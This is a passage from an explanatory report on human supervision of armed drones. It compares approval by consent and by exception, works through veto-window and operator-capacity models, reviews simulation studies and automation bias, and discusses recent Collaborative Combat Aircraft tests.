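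The software then classifies the object by giving it a label and often a score, such as "rocket launcher, 92%". If the picture is sharp enough, the operator can check the label against it, but they have to trust the score. Even if 92 of every 100 objects with that score were launchers in desert tests, the proportion may be different on a muddy forest road.

Next, the software proposes an action, including the weapon, direction of attack and timing. In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte study how fighter pilots could direct drones. They divide a task into an action, a target, criteria for success and constraints such as a time limit. A pilot assigning a task must specify at least the action and the target, and software can often fill in the rest. When the software makes the proposal, the operator can check what appears on the screen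 but has to trust the rest. Dudek and Schulte recommend describing the planned chain of actions to the pilot before the drone begins.

The evidence on the screen may be a single still image with a label and a map position. A fuller request would add the last two minutes of video, the other labels the software considered and the age of the position. The operator also needs to know the reasons for a proposal. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe a study in which Emily Roth and colleagues showed people plans that software had made for teams of drones. The participants understood the plans but not the rationale behind them, so they could not judge how good a plan was or predict what would happen if they changed it. In the truck example, an operator might see that the drone will attack from the north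 without knowing why. The software may have chosen that direction to protect a nearby house, or it may not have detected the house.

The operator's check is most valuable when it draws on information the software lacks. The operator may know that friendly troops are using the road, or that headquarters cancelled the attack a minute ago. Looking again at the same image is a weaker check, because a blurred picture can mislead a person as well as a program. The software's label may also influence what the operator sees. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking the evidence. Even a careful operator has to trust that the intelligence and the list of protected sites are up to date.

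The operator then answers yes or no, or asks for another look. If several requests are open, or the software updates one while the operator is reading it, the operator needs to be sure which request they are answering. Designers can help by attaching each answer to one target and one version of the request, and by making the answer expire after a set time.

The scene can change before the operator's answer reaches the drone over the data link. If the check takes 20 seconds and the link adds two, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour will have travelled about 300 metres since the drone took the picture. The operator approved an attack on a truck on an empty stretch of road, and has to trust the software to hold fire if the truck has since stopped beside a bus. An acknowledgement from the drone would at least confirm that it received the answer.

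The operator can usually call off the attack until the drone releases the weapon. After that, whether the operator can prevent a strike on the target depends on the weapon. A crew can steer a laser-guided missile away from the target by moving the laser spot, while a simple bomb guided to fixed coordinates keeps falling towards them. A countdown on the screen can also mislead the operator. If it reaches zero at the moment of release and a command takes two seconds to arrive, the operator's last chance to stop the attack comes when the display still shows two seconds.

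### What happens if the operator does not answer

An operator who doesn't respond may have checked the target and have no objection, but they may also still be checking, be busy with another drone or have missed the request. In all of these cases, silence lets the machine proceed under management by exception but not under management by consent.

Designers don't have to use one rule for the whole mission. If the operator doesn't answer, the drone could be allowed to keep following the truck but not to fire at it. A request that nobody has opened after ten seconds could go to a second operator, or the software could pause the countdown until someone opens the image. These measures take time, so some targets will escape. Pausing the countdown until someone responds also makes supervision by exception close to supervision by consent.

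### A 15-second window

The choice between consent and exception matters most when operators often run out of time. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds on average to check a request, and checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are shorter than the average and a few take much longer. The share of checks still unfinished after *t* seconds is then e^(−*t*/20). With a 15-second window, e^(−0.75), or about 47%, of checks would be unfinished when time runs out.

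Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, 95 correct and five wrong. For simplicity, assume that operators always reach the right answer if they finish checking and give no answer if they don't.

| Expected result from 100 proposals | Exception | Consent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on correct targets | 95 | 50 |
| Attacks on wrong targets | 2.4 | 0 |
| Correct targets lost because the request lapsed | 0 | 45 |

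Under exception, the 47 unfinished checks all end in attacks, two or three of them on the wrong target, while under consent the requests lapse. Exception therefore adds 19 correct attacks for every wrong one, which is the ratio of correct to mistaken proposals. Commanders who chose exception on these figures would be accepting that a wrong strike is less than 19 times as bad as a missed target. Few would accept that if the wrong target might be a family in a pickup truck, but they might if the drone were defending a ship against incoming missiles.

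The window has to be much longer than the average check for nearly all checks to finish. With a 30-second window, about 22% would still be unfinished, and a 60-second window would reduce that to 5%. Halving the average checking time would help as much as doubling the window. The usable window can also be shorter than the nominal one. If the operator takes five seconds to notice the request and link delay adds another two, only eight of the 15 seconds remain, and 67% of checks would be unfinished.

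These results depend on the exponential distribution, which is convenient but probably overstates how many checks are very quick. It implies that almost one check in ten takes less than two seconds. If checking times were instead spread evenly between 10 and 30 seconds, the average would still be 20 seconds, but 75% of checks would be unfinished after 15. If every check took exactly 20 seconds, none would finish in time. Designers therefore need to measure how checking times vary, because they can't choose the length of the window from the average alone.

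Operators can also change the outcome by answering before they have finished checking a proposal, so the setting fully determines the outcome only when they don't answer. Under exception, an operator could reject every proposal they hadn't verified, which would give the same results as consent as long as they noticed each request. Under consent, they could approve every unanswered proposal just before its deadline, which would give the same results as exception.

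### How much one approval covers

An approval can cover one truck, or every truck of a certain kind that enters an area over the next two hours. In Dudek and Schulte's scheme, the target of a task can be a fixed point, a moving point, a line or an area. The type of target makes little difference to an order to take photographs, but it changes which vehicles an attack order covers. An order to attack a moving point covers one vehicle that the operator can look at, while an order to attack launchers in an area also covers vehicles that have not arrived yet.

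Suppose 150 ordinary trucks pass through the area in those two hours and the software mistakes 2% of them for launchers. If the drones have enough weapons, a single approval could lead to three attacks on ordinary trucks. If each attack needed its own approval, an operator would have a chance to reject each of the three mistaken requests.

A wide approval moves the human check earlier in the mission. The operator can study the area for villages, find out who uses the road at that time of day, and ask how the software performed in similar terrain. They can also add limits, such as a one-attack maximum, an earlier expiry time, or a no-fire zone around a village. This may be a better check than a hurried look at a blurred image, especially at sea or in a place that civilians have left. But the operator has to trust both the software's classification of each target and their own forecast of who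 will be there. If a column of refugees turns onto the road an hour later, the approval stands until someone withdraws it.

The word "approved" in a mission record is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the approval covered. It could mean that someone examined the truck, or that someone drew a box on a map that morning.

### When the link fails

A drone that needs an operator's consent to attack cannot do so if jamming blocks the approval. But if the link fails after the drone receives approval and before it releases the weapon, the approval remains valid and the operator can no longer withdraw it.

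Designers have to decide in advance what the drone does if jamming cuts the link after the operator approves an attack. Cancelling the attack gives the enemy a reason to jam. The drone could instead complete it, as some Ukrainian drones can do after losing contact. A time limit on the approval is a possible compromise. The drone could complete an attack that was five seconds from release, when little was likely to change, but not one that was ten minutes away.

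Losing contact with a drone is riskier under an area approval, because the drone might attack several more targets. A rule that let it finish the attack in progress but not start another would limit the damage from a wrong decision.

Under management by exception, the drone acts unless the operator vetoes its proposal before a countdown ends. The drone's software can distinguish a silent operator from a broken link if the ground station sends a signal every second, and it can stop the countdown when the signal stops. The countdown still runs if the link works but the operator is looking at another screen.

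### Ruff's comparison of consent, exception and manual control

Heath Ruff and two colleagues (2002) compared manual control, consent and exception in a simulated search for targets. Their 12 participants each controlled one, two or four drones with software that recommended decisions. The recommendations were always correct for one group and correct 95% of the time for the other. The researchers did not tell the participants how reliable the software was.

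In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) summarise the result: consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues report that consent also gave operators the best situation awareness but did not always reduce their self-reported workload. Performance under manual control fell sharply as the number of drones increased.

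Ruff's team compared consent and exception again in 2004, this time with two or four drones, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. This is probably because, when the software announced an action under exception, participants usually carried it out themselves before the time ran out, which in practice turned exception into consent. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that these participants either did not trust the software or were not evaluating its recommendations properly. An early response looks the same in the data whether the participant checked the recommendation or just wanted to clear it from the screen.

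In a follow-up with four drones, the researchers varied the time available for a veto. They still found no difference in performance between consent and exception, but shorter time limits increased the operators' workload and worsened their performance.

### Four simulated drones at MIT

Mitchell and colleagues ran their own experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or officer cadets. Each participant supervised four drones on a 30-minute mission to destroy 19 targets. The drones flew themselves, but had to arm and fire within a 30-second period at each target. Everyone did two sessions. New orders and other events forced them to change the plan seven times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one.

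Each participant used one of four levels of decision support, so only three people tested each level:

| Support | What the software did | Who ordered the firing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (level 1) | Listed targets and times in a table | The operator |
| Passive (level 2) | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active (level 4) | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested which targets to postpone | The operator |
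| Super active (level 6) | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired automatically | The software, unless the operator vetoed it |

At the highest level, a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing. It showed the drone's target, the action and a countdown, and let the operator stop the action. The experiment left out level 5, in which the software proposes an action and waits for approval. It therefore compared management by exception with having operators give the firing orders themselves, and did not test management by consent in Ruff's sense.

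Exception had the best overall score, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. In the harder session, its users scored significantly higher than those with active support, but not significantly higher than those with the table or the plain timeline.

The higher score came with drawbacks. Headquarters sometimes removed a target from the list and alerted the operator with a red message and a sound. The software that fired the weapons did not act on that message, so the operator had to stop the attack. Across all levels, participants wrongly destroyed eight such targets, seven of them in the harder session. Those using exception destroyed more of these targets than those with passive or active support. They also took about as long as the manual group to answer side questions from a commander, which suggests that they had little attention to spare, even though the software fired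 the weapons.

Mitchell and colleagues blame complacency. Users of exception readily changed the drones' routes, which they regarded as their own job, but were slower to interfere with arming and firing, which they regarded as the software's. This is plausible, but the manual group destroyed the most wrong targets, and it had no automatic firing to make it complacent. Mitchell and colleagues attribute those errors to a heavy workload and an overly automatic scanning routine. There were only eight errors in total, and the differences between the levels were not statistically significant. The experiment shows that a 30-second veto does not prevent every wrong strike, but it can't show whether exception leads to more of them than manual firing.

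The scoring system also favoured exception. Operators lost 45 points for wrongly destroying a target, the same number they gained for correctly destroying an average one. In the 15-second example, exception was the better choice if a wrong strike was less than 19 times as bad as a missed target. Under the MIT scoring, the two were about equally bad. The ranking might have been different if each wrong strike had carried a penalty of several hundred points.

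Active support did worst, which surprised the researchers. When its users saw busy periods coming, they tried to rearrange the whole schedule by asking to postpone targets. The simulated headquarters approved such requests with a probability of 1 − e^(−*t*/450), where *t* was the notice in seconds. A request made a minute ahead had only about a 12% chance of approval, but operators kept trying while other drones needed attention. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to their display. It does show that adding advice and alternatives to a screen can leave an operator with less time for the decision at hand.

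Most of the drones' waiting time in the experiment, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, came from operators not realising that a drone needed attention. One drone circled over a target for more than seven minutes and missed the three remaining targets on its route. If silence had counted as permission to fire, an order that the operator had failed to notice could have led to a wrong strike.

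Operators who intervened often did so without the veto button. Those supervising by exception correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times, but used the button for only five of these. The other eight times they deleted the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Counting button presses would therefore have missed most of the interventions. Mitchell and colleagues take the deletions as a sign that the operators understood the situation rather than just clicking on a warning.

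### Why consent can fail

In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter studied how pilots consent to an automated system's actions. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict that the pilots should have noticed before allowing the automation to proceed. Either the instruction contained incompatible goals, or the automation was going to carry out a sound instruction incorrectly.

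The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They had the most difficulty with errors in how the automation would carry out an instruction, above all when it was going to do more than they expected.

These pilots were trained professionals who could refuse the proposal, and the automation waited for their answer. But they checked only that the proposal included what they had asked for, and did not find what else it included. A drone operator could make the same mistake by confirming that the target is the right truck without noticing that the software has chosen a larger weapon.

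### Why the results differ

Olson and Sarter's finding does not contradict Ruff's first experiment, because Olson and Sarter did not compare consent with exception. Consent can work better than exception and still let many errors through. Ruff measured how well people searched for targets under different arrangements, while Olson and Sarter measured how often people noticed something wrong with a proposal.

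The results of Ruff's first experiment and the MIT experiment differ more directly, but the software failed in different ways. In Ruff's study, some participants received wrong recommendations, so a pause for approval gave them a chance to catch the mistakes. The MIT software followed the firing rules reliably and went wrong only when orders changed, which happened a few times in each session. For nearly every target, automatic firing saved the operator time and caused no harm. Management by exception will look good in any experiment where the machine is usually right, time is short and mistakes do little harm.

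The MIT participants without automatic firing also had to start each attack themselves, which takes more work than approving a proposal. A level 5 group might have kept much of the time saved under management by exception while avoiding strikes that went ahead because the operator didn't respond. It might also have approved the wrong targets, as Olson and Sarter's pilots approved flawed plans. The experiment can't show which would have happened. With three people at each level, one unusually good or bad operator could also have changed the ranking.

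None of these studies used a real weapon or put anyone's life at risk. Operators might take more care over a real strike, but they would also face fatigue and worse images. The results support giving operators more time and showing them clearly what the software is about to do, but they don't identify a setting that is safest for every task.

### What the YFQ-44A missile test disclosed

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital" target, one that existed only in the simulation. It was the first missile launch by an American Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) calls the missile a live munition, but a spokesperson quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* said it was inert.

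*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) includes a statement from Anduril describing the sequence. The drone took off, and the company's Lattice software received a target track, a running estimate of an object's position and movement. An operator then tasked the drone with engaging the target, and the drone fired. By this account, a human ordered the attack before the launch, as consent requires. But Anduril did not describe the drone proposing an attack for the operator to judge.

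In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force states its policy that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously and that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, General Dale White said the tests showed that the drones could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters".

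The two statements are compatible if a person authorises the attack and software then carries out the steps to launch the missile. How much the person has decided depends on the parameters. They could specify one missile to be fired immediately at one track, or they could cover any hostile aircraft in a block of airspace for the next ten minutes, leaving software to choose the individual targets. Anduril's description of the July test fits the narrower approval, but the Air Force has not said how broad an approval it would allow in combat.

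It has also not disclosed what the operator saw, how long they had to decide or whether they could withdraw the order before the launch. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, declined to give Breaking Defense further details of the test, citing operational security. The secrecy may be justified, since an enemy who knew the time limits or the rules for a lost link could exploit them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the human check was.

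The test is better evidence for the later steps of the approval sequence than for the earlier ones. It showed that an operator's order could reach the drone and result in a launch. Because the target was simulated, it provided little evidence about whether sensors would identify a real aircraft correctly, or whether an operator would notice if they didn't. The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that earlier flights had checked that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely, which also concerns the later steps.

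The Air Force also says that the operator keeps command and control of the drone "at all times", but an operator cannot command a drone when the link has failed. The promise about weapons could still hold if the drone did not fire without contact, or completed only an attack that a person had already approved. The Air Force has not said publicly which rule it uses.

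## How many aircraft and requests one supervisor can handle

Armed forces want one person to supervise several aircraft, but an operator who could comfortably check one drone's request may let it lapse because another drone needs attention. Researchers' estimates of how many aircraft one person can manage range from one to about a hundred. Much of that range arises because the studies differed in what the person had to do for each vehicle and in how they defined success.

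### The basic fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can manage at once. The basic formula for it comes from work on ground robots and uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance.

Suppose a drone can search unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. While it searches, the operator can give 30 seconds to each of four other drones, and by then the first one needs attention again. The operator can therefore manage five:

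fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, treat five drones per operator as an ideal upper bound. An operator could reach it only if the drones needed help one at a time, at even 30-second intervals, and the operator switched between them instantly and never rested.

Utilisation is the share of time an operator spends actively working on tasks. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once utilisation passed 70%. Each drone in the example takes 30 seconds out of every 150, or 20% of the operator's time, so five drones mean 100% utilisation. Four would take 80%, so a planner who wanted to stay below 70% would assign only three.

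### Adding waiting time

Drones don't take turns so neatly. If two need help at once, one has to wait in a queue while the operator deals with the other. A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything, which can last from seconds to minutes. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the denominator. (A drone also waits while the operator works out what to do about it, but they count that as part of interaction time.)

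fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1, and the limit falls from five drones to three.

The formula counts the time a drone spends waiting as time the operator spent on it. This is reasonable when the operator failed to notice a problem, because that time went unused. It is less reasonable when drones queue, because an operator who keeps one drone waiting is usually helping another. Waiting time also depends on the number of drones, so planners can't measure it with four drones and assume it will be the same with eight. Cummings and Mitchell intend the formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not an exact prediction.

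In data from the MIT experiment with four simulated drones, including waiting time lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, with the smallest reduction under management by exception. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because of unnoticed problems and only 35 seconds because of the queue.

In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) criticizes neglect time for mixing what a robot can do with how a person chooses to pay attention. A drone may be able to search alone for ten minutes, but this frees little time if its operator checks it every minute. Perkins built a new model that separates the two factors. In three experiments, it predicted fan-out significantly better than the older formulas, which had overestimated it. More autonomy therefore raises capacity only if operators change how they divide their attention.

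### Why delay grows faster than the number of aircraft

Delays build up well before an operator is fully occupied. Suppose each drone sends an approval request every two minutes on average, at random moments, and the operator answers requests in the order they arrive. Handling a request takes 20 seconds on average, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, as in the earlier example of a 15-second veto window.

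Each drone then takes up one sixth of the operator's time. With *N* drones, the average time between a request and its answer is 20 ÷ (1 − *N*/6) seconds. The average is 40 seconds with three drones and 120 seconds with five.

| Drones | Operator's utilisation | Average response | Requests still unanswered after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 24 seconds | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 30 seconds | 14% |
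| 3 | 50% | 40 seconds | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 60 seconds | 37% |
| 5 | 83% | 120 seconds | 61% |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

The fourth drone adds 20 seconds to the average response time, and the fifth adds another 60. The operator still spends 20 seconds on each request, so the entire increase is waiting time. Random requests sometimes arrive in bunches, and the operator needs quiet periods to clear the backlog. The operator is free half the time with three drones but only a sixth of the time with five, so a backlog takes much longer to clear and the next bunch often arrives before it is gone.

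The last column of the table matters most for a veto. With no queue, an operator would fail to finish about 5% of checks within 60 seconds. With five drones, 61% of requests would still be unanswered after 60 seconds, even with the same operator skill and image quality.

Under management by exception, the drone acts when a request's time runs out, and the request leaves the queue. This shortens the wait for the remaining requests, so the system appears to handle a heavy load better, but it does so by carrying out some attacks that nobody has finished checking.

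### Where real operators break the assumptions

The model assumes that requests arrive independently, but in combat a single event can trigger several at once. If an enemy radar switches on, every drone nearby may send a request about it within a few seconds, and the delays will be longer than those in the table.

The model also assumes that drones keep sending new requests while earlier ones are open. This fits a drone that continues searching and flagging objects, but a drone might instead circle until it gets an answer. In a standard variant of the model that covers this case, with the same average times, the response takes an average of about 26 seconds with three drones and 36 with five, far less than 120. With ten drones it averages 89 seconds, but each drone would spend more than 40% of its time waiting for an answer.

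Switching between drones also takes time. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, includes the time operators need to understand the vehicles' circumstances and choose which one to help. If this added five seconds to each request in the main example, the average response time with four drones would rise from 60 seconds to 150. With five drones, requests would arrive faster than the operator could answer them.

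Crandall and colleagues also model how operators choose among vehicles, because people don't always take requests in order. Handling the quick requests first lowers the average wait, but the difficult ones then wait longest, and those are often the ones that most need human judgment. Operators may also speed up as a backlog grows, making response times shorter than the model predicts, possibly because they check less thoroughly.

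Finally, the model treats the drones as separate jobs, although they may share airspace or work on the same target. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones relatively manageable but had more difficulty with more than six. The researchers attribute this mainly to interactions between aircraft, which they describe as growing exponentially. The number of pairs grows more slowly than that, but still steeply, from three pairs with three drones to 15 with six. If an operator has to keep the drones in each pair from interfering with each other, each additional drone creates more work than the last.

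### Capacity in simulated missions

In one of the larger experiments, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles in flight, redirect them to urgent new targets and handle side tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three performance measures and had poorer situation awareness. The results also supported 70% utilisation as a warning level. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

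Twelve missiles is a high number for one person, but the task explains much of it. The missiles flew themselves at high speed on one-way trips, which left little time or fuel for human intervention. Operators chose which missile to send to a target but did not have to check video to judge whether the target was genuine.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares this result with those of other simulations, in which the division of work between operator and software varied.

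| Simulated job | Who handled navigation | Who handled mission decisions | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying small drones without further help | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot for the route | Software, with consent | Operator | 2 |
| Searching for targets | Software, by consent or exception | Software, with consent | 4 |
| Attacking air defences | Software, with consent | Software offered options or asked for consent | 5 |
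| Directing munitions that search for targets | Software alone | Software, by consent or exception | 8 |
| Redirecting cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, with consent | 12 |

The comparison concludes that capacity levels off at four or five vehicles under management by consent, and rises to between eight and 12 only when the navigation or mission loop uses management by exception. The cruise missile study does not fit this conclusion well, because its operators handled 12 vehicles under management by consent in the mission loop. Fully automatic navigation may explain the increase better than management by exception does.

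The numbers are also hard to compare because most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. A different method assigned penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays. It predicted that performance would fall significantly beyond about five armed drones and the best number was between two and four. An operator may be able to control five drones but get better results with three.

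*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of civilian drones, found a similar gap between output and understanding. Six experienced pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset, with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. Their scores for awareness of the drones' status fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with 15. Their average workload rating rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 on a ten-point scale.

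Total output rose with fleet size, from about 200 inspection points to 380 and then 480. If capacity is measured by work completed, 15 drones was the best fleet size, even though the pilots knew less about what each one was doing. Output per drone fell in the largest fleet, perhaps partly because the area had only 532 points to inspect.

With five drones, the pilots had time to improve routes, but with 15 they mostly left the automation alone until an alert sounded. One said that 15 should be tried only in a simulator. Six pilots are too few to establish a general limit, and they were inspecting buildings, where a missed alert is far less serious than a mistaken strike.

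### Alerts that operators could not read in time

The amount of text on the screen can limit a supervisor's capacity even with a small fleet. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examines how people keep track of drones that explain their own actions during a search for a missing person. A drone might report that it had detected mist and would fly lower and slower.

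In an early exercise, 26 students watched recordings of simulated missions, and 83% could not understand or verify all the simultaneous events. The researchers then shortened some explanations and moved key details next to each drone on the map. After these changes, 78 online participants each watched one of five 90-second recordings, and seven people with drone expertise watched all five.

When a single drone reacted correctly to a single event, everyone understood what it was doing and why. Two events at once were much harder to follow. With brief explanations, 64% of the online participants were aware of both events, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Each recording had only about 16 participants on average, so a few people could account for the difference.

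Experts also had trouble keeping up. One had time to read the details for only one drone, and another found it hard to read everything because events followed each other so quickly. The online participants' most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

Participants also checked less of the evidence when there were two events instead of one. With one event, more than 80% of the online participants looked at the drone's video or wanted to. With two, only about 20% reported viewing both relevant videos. Five of the seven experts accepted a false report that a drone had found a person, even though it was the only event in the recording. Spare capacity therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but an operator without it may never look at the evidence.

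In the study, two simultaneous alerts could be too many for participants to follow, even with only four drones on the screen. The participants watched recordings and had no controls, so the study did not measure how many drones they could command.

### NATO, CODE and OFFSET

Military demonstrations used more realistic settings but provided less precise measurements. A NATO task group organised a series between 2008 and 2011 to explore how one person could supervise several unmanned vehicles. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the group's report, Draper and van Breda (2012) explain that several projects were making vehicles more autonomous, but little was known about how best to combine this autonomy with human decisions. The demonstrations tried out interfaces for combining the two, but did not test under controlled conditions how many vehicles one person could manage.

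In its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment programme, or CODE, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, tried to get drones to share information and divide up tasks themselves, so that they could continue when an enemy jammed their links. UPI reported that in tests in 2018, a mission commander directed the drones until the testers degraded or cut off communications, and that the drones then adapted to unexpected threats with very little contact.

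In the final demonstration of its CODE programme, held in Arizona in February 2019, DARPA flew six real aircraft alongside up to 14 virtual ones (DARPA, 2019). The drones completed their objectives even when they had no communications or GPS. The programme's manager said that existing procedures required at least one operator for each drone, but that with CODE one operator could command several (quoted in Intelligence Community News, *DARPA tests CODE program for collaborative autonomous systems*).

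CODE lengthened the neglect time in the fan-out formula. The drones could do more before they needed help, which freed the operator for other work. But the 20 aircraft on the map do not show that one supervisor can handle 20, especially since a mission team was tracking them.

Another DARPA programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. In its final field exercise in 2021, one commander deployed a swarm of about 100 robots. Researchers estimated that the commander's workload often exceeded their threshold for overload, although the commander still completed the missions.

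The commander could manage so many robots by assigning tactics, such as surrounding a building, to groups instead of directing each robot. This shows that one person can launch a large swarm and keep a mission going, but not that the same person could examine 100 separate proposals to use a weapon.

### Routing aircraft and judging targets

An operator may be able to supervise many more drones when monitoring their routes than when using them to search for targets. Porat and colleagues measured a similar difference with experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room.

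Porat and colleagues' first study concerned the health of the aircraft. Five operators initially compared 13 readings from each drone with a paper checklist, which took about five minutes per drone. The researchers then added coloured warnings for abnormal values, along with other aids, and one operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones. In a second study, ten operators managed missions and payloads, including the cameras, and the limit was three drones per operator.

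Better displays greatly improved the health checks because software can compare a temperature with its permitted range. It can't determine as easily whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel, so someone still has to look at the image.

Even occasional target checks can overload an operator. Suppose an operator supervises 12 drones, and each needs five seconds of help with its route every two minutes. This takes 50% of the operator's time, well below the 70% warning level. If each drone also finds a possible target every 20 minutes, and the operator needs a minute to judge it, these checks take another 60%. The total is then 110%, more than one operator can handle. To stay below 70%, the operator could supervise at most seven drones.

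Porat and colleagues found that teams generally performed better than a single operator controlling the same number of vehicles. A single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating. The researchers shifted from looking for a maximum number of drones per person to studying how to distribute missions among people and drones.

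A fighter pilot directing drones from a single-seat cockpit cannot easily hand a difficult request to the next workstation.

### How many Collaborative Combat Aircraft per pilot

*Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that proposed ratios for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. It isn't clear how many the US Air Force currently expects one person to manage. In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single CCA.

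That December, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that the service could be "drowning people in the data" once it had connected all its systems. He also said, more generally, that the mental load was already overwhelming operators.

The problem is worse when the pilot must also fly an aircraft. Suppose flying and fighting take up half of the pilot's time, so that a request needing 20 seconds of attention takes 40 seconds to clear. If each CCA sends a request every two minutes, the queue model gives an average response time of two minutes with two CCAs. With three, the pilot could not keep up. These request rates are invented, but they show how much a pilot's ability to handle a ratio of 3:1 or 8:1 depends on how often the drones need an answer.

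General Cropsey's solution is to make a pilot's decisions about where to point sensors and what to shoot as intuitive as using a phone. Phones are extremely complex inside, Cropsey pointed out, yet anyone can use one by touching the screen. Cropsey also wants the Air Force to work out its mistakes in simulators before it risks people in the air.

Task-level commands could reduce the number of requests. If a pilot can tell a CCA to protect one side of the formation and leave the manoeuvring to its software, the drone might need help once every eight minutes instead of every two. Eight CCAs would then send no more requests than two did before. Pilots in the *FleetScape* study asked for a similar improvement, the ability to control drones in groups. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* found that people could manage teams of drones without directing each one.

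The drawback is that the pilot sees less of what each drone is doing. Perkins found that very large teams needed group commands, but that these commands made it harder for operators to observe and direct individual members. Phone users can ignore the electronics because they don't have to approve what they do, but a pilot responsible for a missile launch may need some of the details that a simple display leaves out.

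Better coordination software also does not remove the time needed for approvals. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, with a human who sets the goals and approves consequential actions. If each aircraft needed only one approval an hour, and each approval took 20 seconds, one person would need about 67 minutes to handle each hour's requests.

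Weapons requests are especially hard to combine. A pilot can move eight CCAs with one order, but if the CCAs detect eight unknown aircraft in different parts of the sky, each could be an enemy, a friend or an airliner. Approving all eight attacks at once would save button presses, but the pilot would still have to identify each aircraft.

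## Why supervisors accept wrong recommendations, and what helps

A supervisor with plenty of time to examine a proposed target can still approve the wrong one. Researchers have identified four separate reasons: people defer to the machine's prompts, stop looking closely because errors are rare, lose track of the situation while the machine does the work, and lose the skill to do the work themselves. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

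### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a farm truck that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as a bus stopping beside the truck.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest figures. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were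 always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one of these students followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

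The students did this even though they did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it was about 82% reliable, when its announcements and its instructions were each 94% reliable. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) compares this to social loafing. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, and they seem to treat the computer as another member of the group.

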